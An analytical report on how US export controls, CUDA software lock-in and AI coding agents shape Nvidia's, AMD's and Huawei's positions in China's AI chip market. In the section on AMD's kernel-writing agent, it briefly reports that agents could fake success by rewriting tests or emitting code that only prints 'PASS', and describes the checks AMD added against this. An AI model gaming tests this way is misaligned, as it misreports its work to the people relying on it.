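Suppose a developer values an ecosystem at a + bn, where a is the quality of its chips, n is the share of local developers who use it, and b is the value of having every local developer on it. Moving to the other ecosystem has a switching cost, s. Let the incumbent's chips have a quality of 10 and the rival's 6, with b = 4 and s = 3, and let nine in ten local developers start with the incumbent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

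| Situation | Value of the incumbent | Value of the rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sales | 10 + 3.6 = 13.6 | 6 + 0.4 − 3 = 3.4 | Incumbent |
| Controls cap the incumbent's chip at 5 | 5 + 3.6 = 8.6 | 6 + 0.4 − 3 = 3.4 | Incumbent |
| Sales resume after a full cut-off | 10 + 0.4 − 3 = 7.4 | 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 | Rival |
| Sales resume with a far better chip | 14 + 0.4 − 3 = 11.4 | 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 | Incumbent |
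| Sales resume and switching is free | 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 | 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 | Incumbent |

Users stay with the incumbent even though the performance cap makes its chip worse than the rival's. A full cut-off forces them to switch, which reverses the market shares. When sales resume, they stay with the rival for the same reasons they once stayed with the incumbent.

A developer moves only if the other ecosystem's chips are better by more than b times the difference in shares, plus s, which here is 4 × 0.8 + 3 = 6.2. Before the cut-off, the rival's chips would have to be more than 6.2 points better than the incumbent's to attract anyone. Afterwards, the incumbent's chips have to be more than 6.2 points better than the rival's, which means a quality above 12.2. When the gap is smaller than 6.2 in either direction, developers stay where they are.

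The last row shows how much this depends on the switching cost. If switching is free, users return to the incumbent even with its old chip. But they would never have left, because the rival was worth only 6.4 to them, against 13.6 for the incumbent.

New developers have no switching cost. Someone who starts work after the cut-off ends compares 10.4 with 9.6 and picks the incumbent. Newcomers' choices raise the incumbent's share, and once it passes three-eighths, older developers also gain by going back. So in a fast-growing industry, a temporary ban might not do lasting damage to the incumbent unless the local government keeps newcomers away from the incumbent's chips. China's restrictions on importing the H200 do this, whatever their purpose.

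The example is too simple in three important ways. It implies that users would stay with an incumbent whose chip was worthless (3.6 against 3.4), although even good software is useless on a useless chip. It assumes that everyone can buy as many chips as they want, which isn't true of Huawei's. It also counts only local developers, although a Chinese firm using Nvidia's chips benefits from kernels written in California. Those kernels would still exist after a cut-off, so the incumbent would be worth more to returning users than the table implies.

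### What a CUDA user depends on

The number b covers several kinds of dependence, and AMD's difficulties illustrate each of them. Most of the tests below use vLLM or SGLang, two open-source inference engines. An engine takes in users' requests, groups them, and calls the kernels that run the model. Both engines work on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so in principle a firm can change chips and keep its engine.

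Tuned kernels are one reason users stay with Nvidia's software. An engine that finds no tuned kernel can often fall back on a slow, generic PyTorch version. Engines also use third-party libraries written only for CUDA. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) gives the example of LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate results so that the model does not have to reread a long conversation. One LMCache feature relied on a CUDA-only library, and developers had to rewrite three kernels before the feature would work on AMD's chips.

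AMD's software, ROCm, sometimes lacks a more basic function. When HBM fills up, an engine can move some of the stored results to the server's ordinary memory. Until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for copying many blocks of data in one batch, so vLLM had to copy them one after another. This made the transfer so inefficient that none of AMD's best results on one large model used ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* notes that no specification sheet would show this gap.

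Installation can be an obstacle too. Mooncake, a tool that moves stored results between machines, came ready to install for CUDA and for MUSA, the platform of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads. AMD users had to build it from source code until an AMD engineer, Andy Luo, noticed the problem and added a package.

Nvidia's users also depend on tests that other people run. vLLM's maintainers refuse any change that fails certain automatic tests, called blocking tests, and most of these run on Nvidia's chips. A programmer can therefore break something on AMD's chips without knowing it. Shan, Nishball and Xie report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026) that AMD wanted to match 90 per cent of Nvidia's blocking tests by July 2026, but missed the target after its managers moved the test machines to other work.

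The hardest part of Nvidia's software to copy is the way its components work together. Large AI services run prefill and decode on separate machines and spread the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. CUDA tools have supported the two techniques together since early 2024, while AMD published its first recipe for combining them in January 2026. AMD's engineers can now combine many such techniques, but a combination that works for one model may fail for another.

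Customers' own code is another reason they stay. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, companies have built millions of lines of code and working routines on CUDA, and internal Amazon documents once described CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's own AI chips.

Nvidia has not always resisted compatibility, as Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts it would. In 2025 its engineers told SemiAnalysis that they would not help AMD keep up with changes to Nvidia's communication library. In June 2026, however, the maintainers of NIXL, Nvidia's open-source library for moving data between machines, accepted code that lets the library run on AMD's chips. They accepted it once Luo had shown that it did not affect CUDA users.

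### AMD as the comparison case

AMD can sell its best chips almost everywhere, so export controls do not explain its software problems. Weak chips do not explain them either, since AMD's MI355X has 1.5 times as much HBM as Nvidia's B200, the chip most of these tests compare it with. The difference between the two chips in use is therefore a fair but rough measure of how much Nvidia's software helps.

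DeepSeek designed its V4 model partly for Huawei's chips and released it in late April 2026. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how the model ran from the first day. On Nvidia's chips it worked immediately in both vLLM and SGLang. On AMD's MI355X it produced one or two tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, far slower than people read. The MI355X could not yet run the model's native format, which stores much of the model as 4-bit numbers, so it ran a larger 8-bit version.

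Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, also failed. One of its kernels was written for models that handle data in blocks of 4,096 numbers, but the larger version of V4 uses 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the engine produced nonsense at its default settings, until SemiAnalysis supplied a fix. So Nvidia's advantage on launch day came from open-source projects, with help from its engineers, rather than from its own engine. That fits Katz and Shapiro's account, in which other people write software for the machine that most users own.

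AMD recovered quickly. By day 26 its engineers had raised the MI355X's throughput in SGLang more than a hundredfold on the same hardware. Nearly all the improvement came from replacing PyTorch fallbacks with tuned kernels. Getting the 4-bit format to work gave one of the largest gains. A new kernel for an operation in every layer of the model then took the MI355X past Nvidia's older H200 for the first time, when each user was served at lower speeds.

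The hundredfold gain is less impressive than it sounds because the starting point was so poor. Nvidia's results also improved over the same weeks. With vLLM, the B200 went from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 by 5 June, again through software alone. AMD's version of vLLM was still far behind Nvidia's in June. But the episode suggests that a well-staffed rival can close much of a software gap in weeks when what it lacks is a set of kernels for one model.

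AMD does worse in newer tests. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis published AgentX, a test that imitates coding agents, which hold long conversations with a model and call it many times. The team recorded 393 of its own sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, removed the content but kept the timing and length of each request, and replayed them on different chips. In the DeepSeek V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Requests like these depend as much on storing and moving earlier results as on arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues compared cost as well as speed, and their results varied widely between models.

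| Model | Open-source engines | AMD's own engine, ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AMD level with the B200 on vLLM until 21 August, then behind | Faster than the B200 on vLLM, but not on SGLang |
| Kimi K3 | AMD unusable on long sessions in the first week | Cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 rack at some response times |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens per second per user | Cheaper than the GB300 rack over part of the range |
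| Qwen3.5 | Nvidia more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user | |
| MiniMax M3 | Nvidia far ahead | |

On GLM 5.3 with SGLang at 150 tokens per second, Nvidia would cost less per answer even if AMD gave its chips away, because the operator would still have to pay for power and space. ATOM does better, but Quilici and colleagues know of only one production user, a small advertising unit at Alibaba, and say that most laboratories avoid it because it lacks too many features.

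The performance AMD has to match keeps changing, as it did with MiniMax M3. In July Shan and colleagues reported that AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on that model by using ATOM. A month later Nvidia was far ahead on AgentX's long sessions, and Quilici and colleagues blamed AMD's managers for rewarding only work on short, single questions. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls its result a snapshot, and the DeepSeek result changed within days when vLLM's developers and Nvidia improved their code.

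*AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), a July comparison by the consultancy Signal65, favours AMD. It put the MI355X ahead by 30 per cent on one model and 27 per cent on another. On a third, the MI355X reached 86 per cent of the B200's speed, though it led when many users were active at once. The comparison gave an average rental price of $4.71 for AMD's chip and $7.80 for Nvidia's. These results and the AgentX results can both be right, because software that one team has tuned for one model on one kind of work may do badly on another. A buyer who expects to run many models will still pay something for an ecosystem where new models usually work on the first day.

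AMD is paying customers to switch from Nvidia. According to Shan and colleagues' July article, it has promised OpenAI and Meta shares that could be worth about 105 per cent of what they spend on its chips. They get the full amount only if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Farrell and Klemperer expect this kind of pricing when a newcomer needs early users. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect it too, since a challenger that owns its technology can pay customers to switch and earn the money back later. Anthropic has said it will install two gigawatts of AMD's chips, so the largest buyers can evidently afford to use more than one ecosystem.

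Those large buyers still have to compare alternatives with Nvidia hardware that keeps improving. Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as the GB300 rack when serving DeepSeek V4 at 160 tokens per second per user. Even if the real gain is much smaller, Vera Rubin is like the far better chip in the worked example, which wins users back despite having the smaller share.

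Older Nvidia chips benefit less from CUDA than newer ones. The H200, which the United States now allows Nvidia to sell to China, is from the older Hopper generation. Hopper chips run Moonshot's Kimi K3 poorly, largely because nobody has tuned kernels for that combination. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the gap between generations partly to this lack of engineering attention. The worked example assumed that a cap would lower the quality of the incumbent's chip and leave its software advantage whole. In practice, a cap that holds buyers to old chips also reduces that advantage. Chinese engineers could write the missing kernels themselves, and their work would add to CUDA.

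### Can AI agents port the code?

If an AI agent can translate CUDA code cheaply, s falls. If it can also write fast kernels for every new model, users depend less on code other people write, so b falls too. The evidence for the first ability is much better than for the second.

The most famous claim that AI can port CUDA is also the weakest. Zuhair's *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend* reported that a Reddit user had moved an entire CUDA backend to ROCm in 30 minutes with Claude Code, and that the only difficulty was a difference in how the two platforms lay out data. The user did not identify the code or say how fast it ran, and Zuhair noted that a simple port is not hard when ROCm resembles CUDA so closely. The Next Web reported a bigger claim from Jeremy Nixon, founder of the start-up Infinity, that its agents had rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chip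 firm D-Matrix in about ten hours. This would mean more because D-Matrix's chip is different and not a CUDA imitation, but Nixon has a product to sell and did not compare the result with software that specialists had tuned by hand.

Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD's chips, according to Shan and colleagues' July article. That software is a large private system, the kind of customer code that is supposed to tie firms to Nvidia. Making it fast enough for millions of users may take much longer than getting it to run.

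At SemiAnalysis, a team of two and a half engineers used agents to prepare tests for new models on several chips at once. The agents found the causes of failures in vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM and wrote fixes, some of which the projects adopted. The team thinks such a small group could not have done this three to six months earlier. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but in July 2026 it said AMD had a "great chance", provided it fixes its rack production problems and gets its developers enough machines.

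AMD has also built an agent called GEAK to write and tune kernels. Using it to rewrite one operation made a model about 21.8 per cent faster overall on the MI355X. On the grouped multiplications that mixture-of-experts models need, speedups levelled off at about 1.1 times. These gains are useful but small compared with the gaps that AgentX measured.

Checking the results takes much of the effort. An early version of GEAK sometimes scored the original kernel instead of the agent's replacement, and agents could fake success by rewriting the tests. AMD's tools now undo changes agents make to their tests and look for code that only prints "PASS". Even when agents don't cheat, some errors are hard to see. One fault in AMD's software made DeepSeek's R1 model write fluent but wrong answers, and it scored zero on a set of school maths problems. After AMD fixed the fault, the model still scored about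 80 per cent when it served 64 requests at once, compared with about 94 per cent at every other load tested.

Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software start-up to Nvidia, told The Next Web that verification is now the biggest bottleneck. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular sells software that runs on many makers' chips, called the excitement about coding agents "very overblown", because writing code is a small part of making software ready for production. Lattner's company would benefit if fewer developers depended on CUDA, which makes the scepticism more credible. Agents also have few public examples of chip software to learn from, and Nvidia uses agents to improve CUDA.

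AMD's engineers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia gives its own developers. The shortage has worsened as each engineer has begun to run dozens of AI agents, each of which needs chips to test its work. Huawei probably faces a worse version of this problem, because it cannot sell the Ascend chips that its programmers use for testing. The controls on memory and chipmaking tools may therefore slow Huawei's software development as well as its chip output.

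So far, agents seem to have reduced the effort of switching more than they have reduced the value of other people's work. In the worked example, this puts s close to zero and leaves b near 4. Users would still stay if the incumbent's chip were capped (8.6 against 6.4), and they would return after a full cut-off, though by a small margin (10.4 against 9.6).

If agents could also supply fast, reliable kernels for each new model, b might fall to 1. The capped chip would then be worth 5.9 and the rival's 6.1, and users would leave. They would return just as readily when the incumbent's best chips became available again, because those would be worth 10.1 against the rival's 6.9. Easier porting would make Nvidia's share in China depend more on what the controls allow at the time and less on what they banned years before.

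## How the controls move Chinese buyers to domestic chips

For years Beijing urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and chipmaking tools, but most bought foreign ones, which were better. Export controls added the risk that future orders or spare parts from foreign suppliers will not arrive. Companies that take this risk seriously may accept a worse domestic product even without government pressure.

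### Fear, subsidies and first customers

As an illustration, suppose a chip factory values a foreign machine at 100 and a domestic one at 80. If the foreign supplier were cut off, the factory would lose 60, because the machine needs parts and servicing and the production line stops without it. Managers put the chance of a cut-off at one in four, so the expected loss is 15. A government subsidy makes the domestic machine worth 10 more.

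| Situation | Foreign machine | Domestic machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subsidy nor fear | 100 | 80 | Foreign |
| Subsidy only | 100 | 90 | Foreign |
| Fear only | 85 | 80 | Foreign |
| Both | 85 | 90 | Domestic |

Subsidies and export controls can together lead a Chinese buyer to choose domestic chips when neither would alone. In that case it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the sale each one caused, since removing either would cancel it.

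A supplier's first sale also makes the second easier, because it brings revenue and a customer who runs the machine all day and finds its faults better than a subsidised laboratory can. It gives other factories a working example to copy. Before the controls, each factory had a reason to let another go first. Because the controls threaten the whole industry at once, each buyer expects the others to move too.

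Fear of being cut off probably matters more for tools than for AI chips, which keep working after a cut-off. Chen Jing, a vice president of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the state newspaper Global Times that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). Shortage explains much of the move to domestic AI chips. Managers of the Chinese chip designer Biren said in May 2026 that cloud companies were willing to test new domestic chips because they could not meet demand for AI services with what they had, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (*华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达*, 2026).

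### The case from CSIS

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS argue that the controls moved Chinese buyers to domestic chips when subsidies had not. They estimate that China has put $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014. China aimed to make 70 per cent of its own chips by the end of 2025 but reached about 30 per cent. In their account, the main obstacle was Chinese customers' reluctance to buy domestic chips, rather than a lack of money. They say the controls brought those customers' purchases into line with what Chinese suppliers planned to make.

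The best evidence for the argument that the controls move Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers comes from chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers held only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, despite seven years of state support. Their share rose to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, the steps that carve patterns into a wafer and lay down new material, it is 40 per cent.

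These gains are probably in older process nodes, as the CSIS team says. Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. This supports the argument about fear, because American rules aim mainly at advanced factories. A company making older chips could in most cases still buy foreign tools, but it chose domestic ones. Officials may also have told it to, or the tools may have become good enough, and the CSIS team mentions both motives among buyers of older chips.

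The jump between 2024 and 2025 may also look bigger than it was. If other factories stocked up on foreign tools in 2024 as CXMT did, foreign suppliers' share that year was unusually high and bound to drop afterwards.

Chinese chipmakers have also been designing out American tools, which means planning production lines that no longer need them. A 2025 CSIS study found that many American toolmakers' sales to China were still growing each year because the industry there was expanding so fast, but much more slowly than they would have without this practice. The estimate comes from the companies, which have an interest in looser rules but also know which orders they lost.

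Two of the CSIS figures support the argument less well. The article presents a 9.8 per cent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 as following the controls, but the controls arrived in October, after most of that year's output had been made. The 30 per cent share in 2025 counts against the controls as well as the subsidies, since by then the controls had been in force for three years. The CSIS team says the shift to domestic suppliers "is attributable to the stimulus of the controls" without comparing it with what would have happened otherwise.

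### Why the market shares disagree

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market range from 40 to 55 per cent for 2025 and from zero to 34 per cent for 2026. Most trace back to a few research firms and banks, which count different things.

Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million cards sold in China in 2025, or 55 per cent, while Chinese firms shipped 1.65 million and AMD 160,000, according to IDC figures reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, down 44 per cent on a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

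It is not clear which Nvidia cards these are. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say whether it includes the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. An Nvidia executive said H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue. If that held through the first half of 2026, the H200s brought in at most about $1.7 billion. That would be about $2,500 for each of the 678,000 cards, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. So most of IDC's cards must be something else, such as old stock, weaker models or chips that entered without a licence. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that Nvidia's share in China was hard to count, but that Ascend had probably overtaken it in the data Huawei could see.

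The figures near zero come from two sources. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported a December 2025 forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share would fall to 8 per cent in 2026, from 66 per cent in 2024 and 54 per cent in 2025. An Associated Press story from June, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), repeated the 8 per cent but put Bernstein's 2025 figure at about 40. Bernstein may have revised its estimate or changed its measure. The second source, The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*, contains the claim that Nvidia's share had "effectively collapsed to zero".

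That claim can only describe licensed sales, and it went out of date within months. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed sales in one quarter, about four-fifths of Huawei's expected quarterly average for 2026, when Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips. Some of the chips Nvidia sold may be among the H200s stuck in Hong Kong. Nvidia has since left China out of its forecast for data-centre revenue (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), so licensed sales may be zero again.

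The CSIS team's forecast that domestic chips would take half the market in 2026 comes from TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), which gave imported chips nearly 30 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent or so is most likely chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reports that TrendForce listed these separately in June 2026 and gave them 20 per cent of the market in 2025. If they do account for the gap, TrendForce's original forecast for Chinese chips of all kinds was about 70 per cent. TrendForce raised that total to 79 per cent in June. By August, when H200 imports had not come through, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the Chinese share of high-end chips near 90 per cent.

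| Analyst | What it measures | Foreign share, 2025 | Foreign share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Cards shipped in China | 59% (Nvidia 55%) | Nvidia 34% (first half) |
| Bernstein, December 2025 | AI chip market | Nvidia 54% | Nvidia 8%, AMD 12% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | AI servers | 34% | 21% (forecast) |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | High-end AI chips | | About 10% (forecast) |
| Morgan Stanley, October 2026 | China's self-sufficiency in AI chips | 65% | 55% (forecast) |

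The figures in Morgan Stanley's row are 100 per cent minus its self-sufficiency rates of 35 and 45 per cent. Such rates usually compare domestic supply with the country's total needs, which would include chips that never appear in a count of Chinese shipments. The gap between IDC's and TrendForce's figures for 2025 is harder to explain, but IDC may count weaker Nvidia cards that TrendForce leaves out.

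Nvidia's share of cards is also a poor guide to its share of computing power. On paper, one Huawei 910C does about five times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H20, so if many of Nvidia's 2025 cards were H20s, IDC's 55 per cent overstates Nvidia's contribution. Counting the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, however, raises the foreign share. An analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) estimates that data centres abroad supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Even if every AI chip inside China were Chinese, foreign chips would presumably still provide most of that 30 per cent.

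The domestic share is different again when measured by spending. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* cites a Bloomberg survey in which executives said domestic products took 30 per cent of their accelerator budgets and expected that to reach 46 per cent within 12 months. All the series that cover more than one year show foreign suppliers losing share, and that trend is more reliable than any single figure.

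### What Beijing decides

Chinese companies made part of this shift under government pressure. In 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. According to CSIS, after Washington approved the H200 for export, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips. The ministry's five-year plan for the communications industry, published in September 2026, calls for a strong push to make computing clusters work with domestic chips.

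The H200 is close to a test of what private buyers want, because Washington allowed its sale and Beijing did not. Chinese technology firms wanted the 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). So four years of controls had not persuaded these firms to give up Nvidia voluntarily. If those cards had entered China in the first half of 2026 without displacing any others, Nvidia's share on IDC's count would have been about 49 per cent instead of 34.

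How much of the shift to domestic chips can be attributed to the controls depends mainly on whether they caused Beijing's refusal. The argument that they did rests on the distrust left by earlier cut-offs. Huo Jianguo, who once headed a research academy on Chinese trade, told Global Times that Washington eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. Nvidia's halt in November, despite American approval, will have added to that distrust.

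Beijing set its 70 per cent target years before Washington restricted AI chips, and the order to telecom operators covered all foreign chips, including many that the United States never controlled. Beijing wanted self-reliance regardless of the controls. The controls probably changed how much it was willing to make its own companies suffer for that goal, since it had not previously accepted a loss as large as turning away 600,000 good chips during a shortage.

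### How much the controls explain

Comparing Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms measures the effect of being listed, not the effect of the controls on the market. Such a comparison would test whether the listed firms raised their research spending, filed more patents or moved to Chinese suppliers. But unlisted firms also fear being listed, and if they switch suppliers too, the two groups will look alike even when the controls have changed both. The comparison can also overstate the effect of the controls. Washington tends to list firms that are already strong in sensitive fields, and Beijing may give them extra money once they are listed, so they might have pulled ahead without any effect from the controls themselves.

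Comparisons across products and countries are rougher but more useful here, as with Chinese internet companies' own chips. The Next Web argues that the controls are pushing China towards ASICs, chips built for a narrow set of tasks, and away from general-purpose GPUs. IDC's count fits this claim. Accelerators other than GPUs, mostly Chinese, reached 1.016 million units in the first half of 2026 and passed GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But the four largest American cloud companies, which can buy any chips they want, have also been speeding up work on their own, as TrendForce observed in a forecast reposted as *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). So some of the Chinese companies' 23 per cent would exist without the controls.

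The years before 2022 offer a baseline for chipmaking tools. If Chinese toolmakers started from nothing in 2014 and reached 15 per cent of their market in 2021, an assumption generous to the subsidies, the same pace would have given them about 24 per cent by 2025. Their actual share was 35 per cent, so a little over half of the 20-point gain since 2021 is above that trend. This excess is closer to a ceiling on the effect of the controls than an estimate of it, because it also includes the end of stockpiling, any increase in subsidies, and the usual faster growth in sales once a product works. Still, the controls are the most likely reason why a share that had barely moved began to climb, and the case for a large substitution effect is strongest in the tool market.

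For AI chips, the timing suggests that cutting off sales moved buyers more than weakening the chips did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, a figure that helps the company's case against them. By Bernstein's estimate it still had 66 per cent in 2024, after two years in which Washington let it sell only weakened chips there. The sharp fall came after April 2025, when first Washington and then Beijing stopped sales of the H20. This fits the worked example of lock-in, in which users put up with a capped chip and leave only when they can no longer buy it.

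Nvidia's share of cards shipped in China fell in 2026 because its own sales dropped and its rivals' sales rose, and the two changes had effects of similar size. In an average half-year of 2025, Nvidia shipped 1.1 million cards in China and everyone else shipped 0.9 million. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 0.7 million and everyone else shipped 1.3 million. Nvidia's share would have fallen from 55 to 43 per cent if only its own sales had changed, and to about 45 per cent if only its rivals' sales had changed. Washington's rules and Beijing's refusals together explain the drop in Nvidia's sales, but nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

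The second part, more Chinese chips, is the one that matters for a rival ecosystem, and the controls contribute less to it than the CSIS argument implies. Chinese suppliers can already sell everything they make. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips, according to an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues. When supply is that short, more demand for Ascend chips raises their price and Huawei's profits but not output, which depends on memory and factory capacity. The controls limit both. On balance, they have probably reduced the number of AI chips China makes in 2026, while giving the makers customers who will pay more and wait longer.

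Those customers may matter more in a few years. Morgan Stanley expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 45 per cent in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027, with 4.8 million domestic chips shipped, as advanced factories and Chinese high-bandwidth memory expand. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts 2.1 million high-end Chinese chips for 2026, so Morgan Stanley's forecast may require output to more than double in a year, though there will be demand for the added chips.

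## How well Chinese software replaces CUDA

A Chinese firm that buys Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's has to run its models on CANN instead of CUDA. By late 2026 CANN could serve leading Chinese models to users, but it took three to five Ascend chips to match one current Nvidia chip. Ascend's disadvantage is much larger in training, and Chinese AI labs still prefer Nvidia for it. How fast CANN improves depends partly on how much those labs use it, because heavy use exposes its faults.

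### How use improves a platform

Nvidia owes much of its software lead to its work with leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI. These companies' models push Nvidia's chips to their limits, exposing slow kernels, wasted memory and congestion between chips. Nvidia fixes these problems in software and accounts for them when designing its next chip.

Huawei could gain in the same way. If a lab runs a demanding model on Ascend chips and some operations fail or run slowly, Huawei's engineers can repair CANN and adjust the design of a later chip. The next lab then meets fewer faults, so it is more willing to use Ascend, and its model exposes new faults to fix. Export controls help start this loop by leaving Chinese labs short of Nvidia's chips. These labs also tend to publish their models, so they may share more about their designs with Huawei than secretive American companies share with Nvidia.

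DeepSeek has begun to adapt its models to Chinese chips. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it said it had chosen the model's number format for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", as Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format that Huawei's 910C does not support directly, so it had to convert them to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip. The Ascend 950, which entered mass production in early 2026, supports FP8 directly.

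DeepSeek also advises chipmakers. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the speed that links between chips need for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek's kernel sends one batch of tokens while it calculates on another, so sending adds no time if it finishes before the calculation does. In the larger version of V4, passing one token through one sub-network takes 6hd arithmetic operations and 3h bytes of traffic, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the inner width of the sub-network. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte.

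A chip gains little from faster links if it does fewer operations than that in the time it takes to send a byte. By Epoch AI's figures, an Ascend 950DT does only about 1,000. For this kind of work, Huawei would gain more by increasing its chips' computing speed than by making the links faster, at least between chips that do not share a congested path. Huawei could use this advice in designing a later Ascend chip, but Nvidia also has access to the report.

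### What CANN contains

CANN includes a runtime, which loads kernels onto the chip, and a library of ready-made kernels. CANN's HCCL library handles communication between chips. A graph compiler plans a sequence of operations in advance, so the chip does not have to launch them one at a time. Huawei's *Open Architecture* also lists Ascend C, a language for writing new kernels, and an adapter that connects CANN to frameworks such as PyTorch.

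Programmers cannot easily port CUDA kernels to Huawei's Ascend chips. An Ascend processor has one kind of core for matrix multiplication and another for vector operations, and each runs its own code, so programmers have to divide the work between them. AMD made porting easier by imitating CUDA, but this is harder for Huawei because its hardware is different from Nvidia's.

Huawei has opened most of this software to outsiders. In August 2025 it promised to open the interfaces to its compiler and to publish the source code of the rest of CANN by 31 December, explaining that it makes its money from hardware (Huawei, 2025). Early in 2026 it announced that it had fully opened CANN (Huawei, 2026). In August 2026 it published the foundations of the compiler itself, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026).

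Open code lets users find and repair faults without waiting for Huawei. It also gives AI coding agents material to practise on. *LiveCANNBench* (2026) tests agents on more than 400 tasks from CANN repositories. Huawei claims four million Ascend developers and more than 3,000 software partners, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). Those totals don't measure how many people write or repair kernels, the work needed for users to improve the code themselves.

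### What hardware-neutral software changes

TileLang is a language for writing kernels that can run on more than one maker's chips. V4 would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, but DeepSeek replaced most of them with larger, faster kernels written in TileLang. Huawei also supports TileLang. If labs write their kernels in it, Huawei can build a compiler that turns TileLang into fast Ascend code instead of persuading labs to learn Ascend C. The compiler is hard to build, but it replaces thousands of smaller tasks.

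In practice, Nvidia's chips are still the reference. DeepSeek adjusted TileLang so that TileLang kernels could match handwritten CUDA kernels bit for bit. It tested its mixture-of-experts kernel on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times in ordinary inference, but it published the CUDA version. A hardware-neutral language also doesn't always give the best speed. Shan and colleagues recorded that AMD's engineers used TileLang for one of V4's attention kernels, then replaced it with a Triton version.

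The inference engine vLLM similarly lets users give the same commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips, though on Ascend a plugin, vLLM-Ascend, replaces large parts of the engine. This leaves users with less to learn but gives Huawei a second body of code to keep up to date. Because TileLang and vLLM work on both companies' chips, a lab that uses them to move to Ascend can return to Nvidia almost as easily.

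### DeepSeek's failed training run

DeepSeek's first serious attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Government officials had encouraged it to use them after its R1 model became famous in January 2025. DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems training its next model, R2, according to three sources in a Financial Times report quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but that the team still could not complete a successful run. DeepSeek delayed the model, went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

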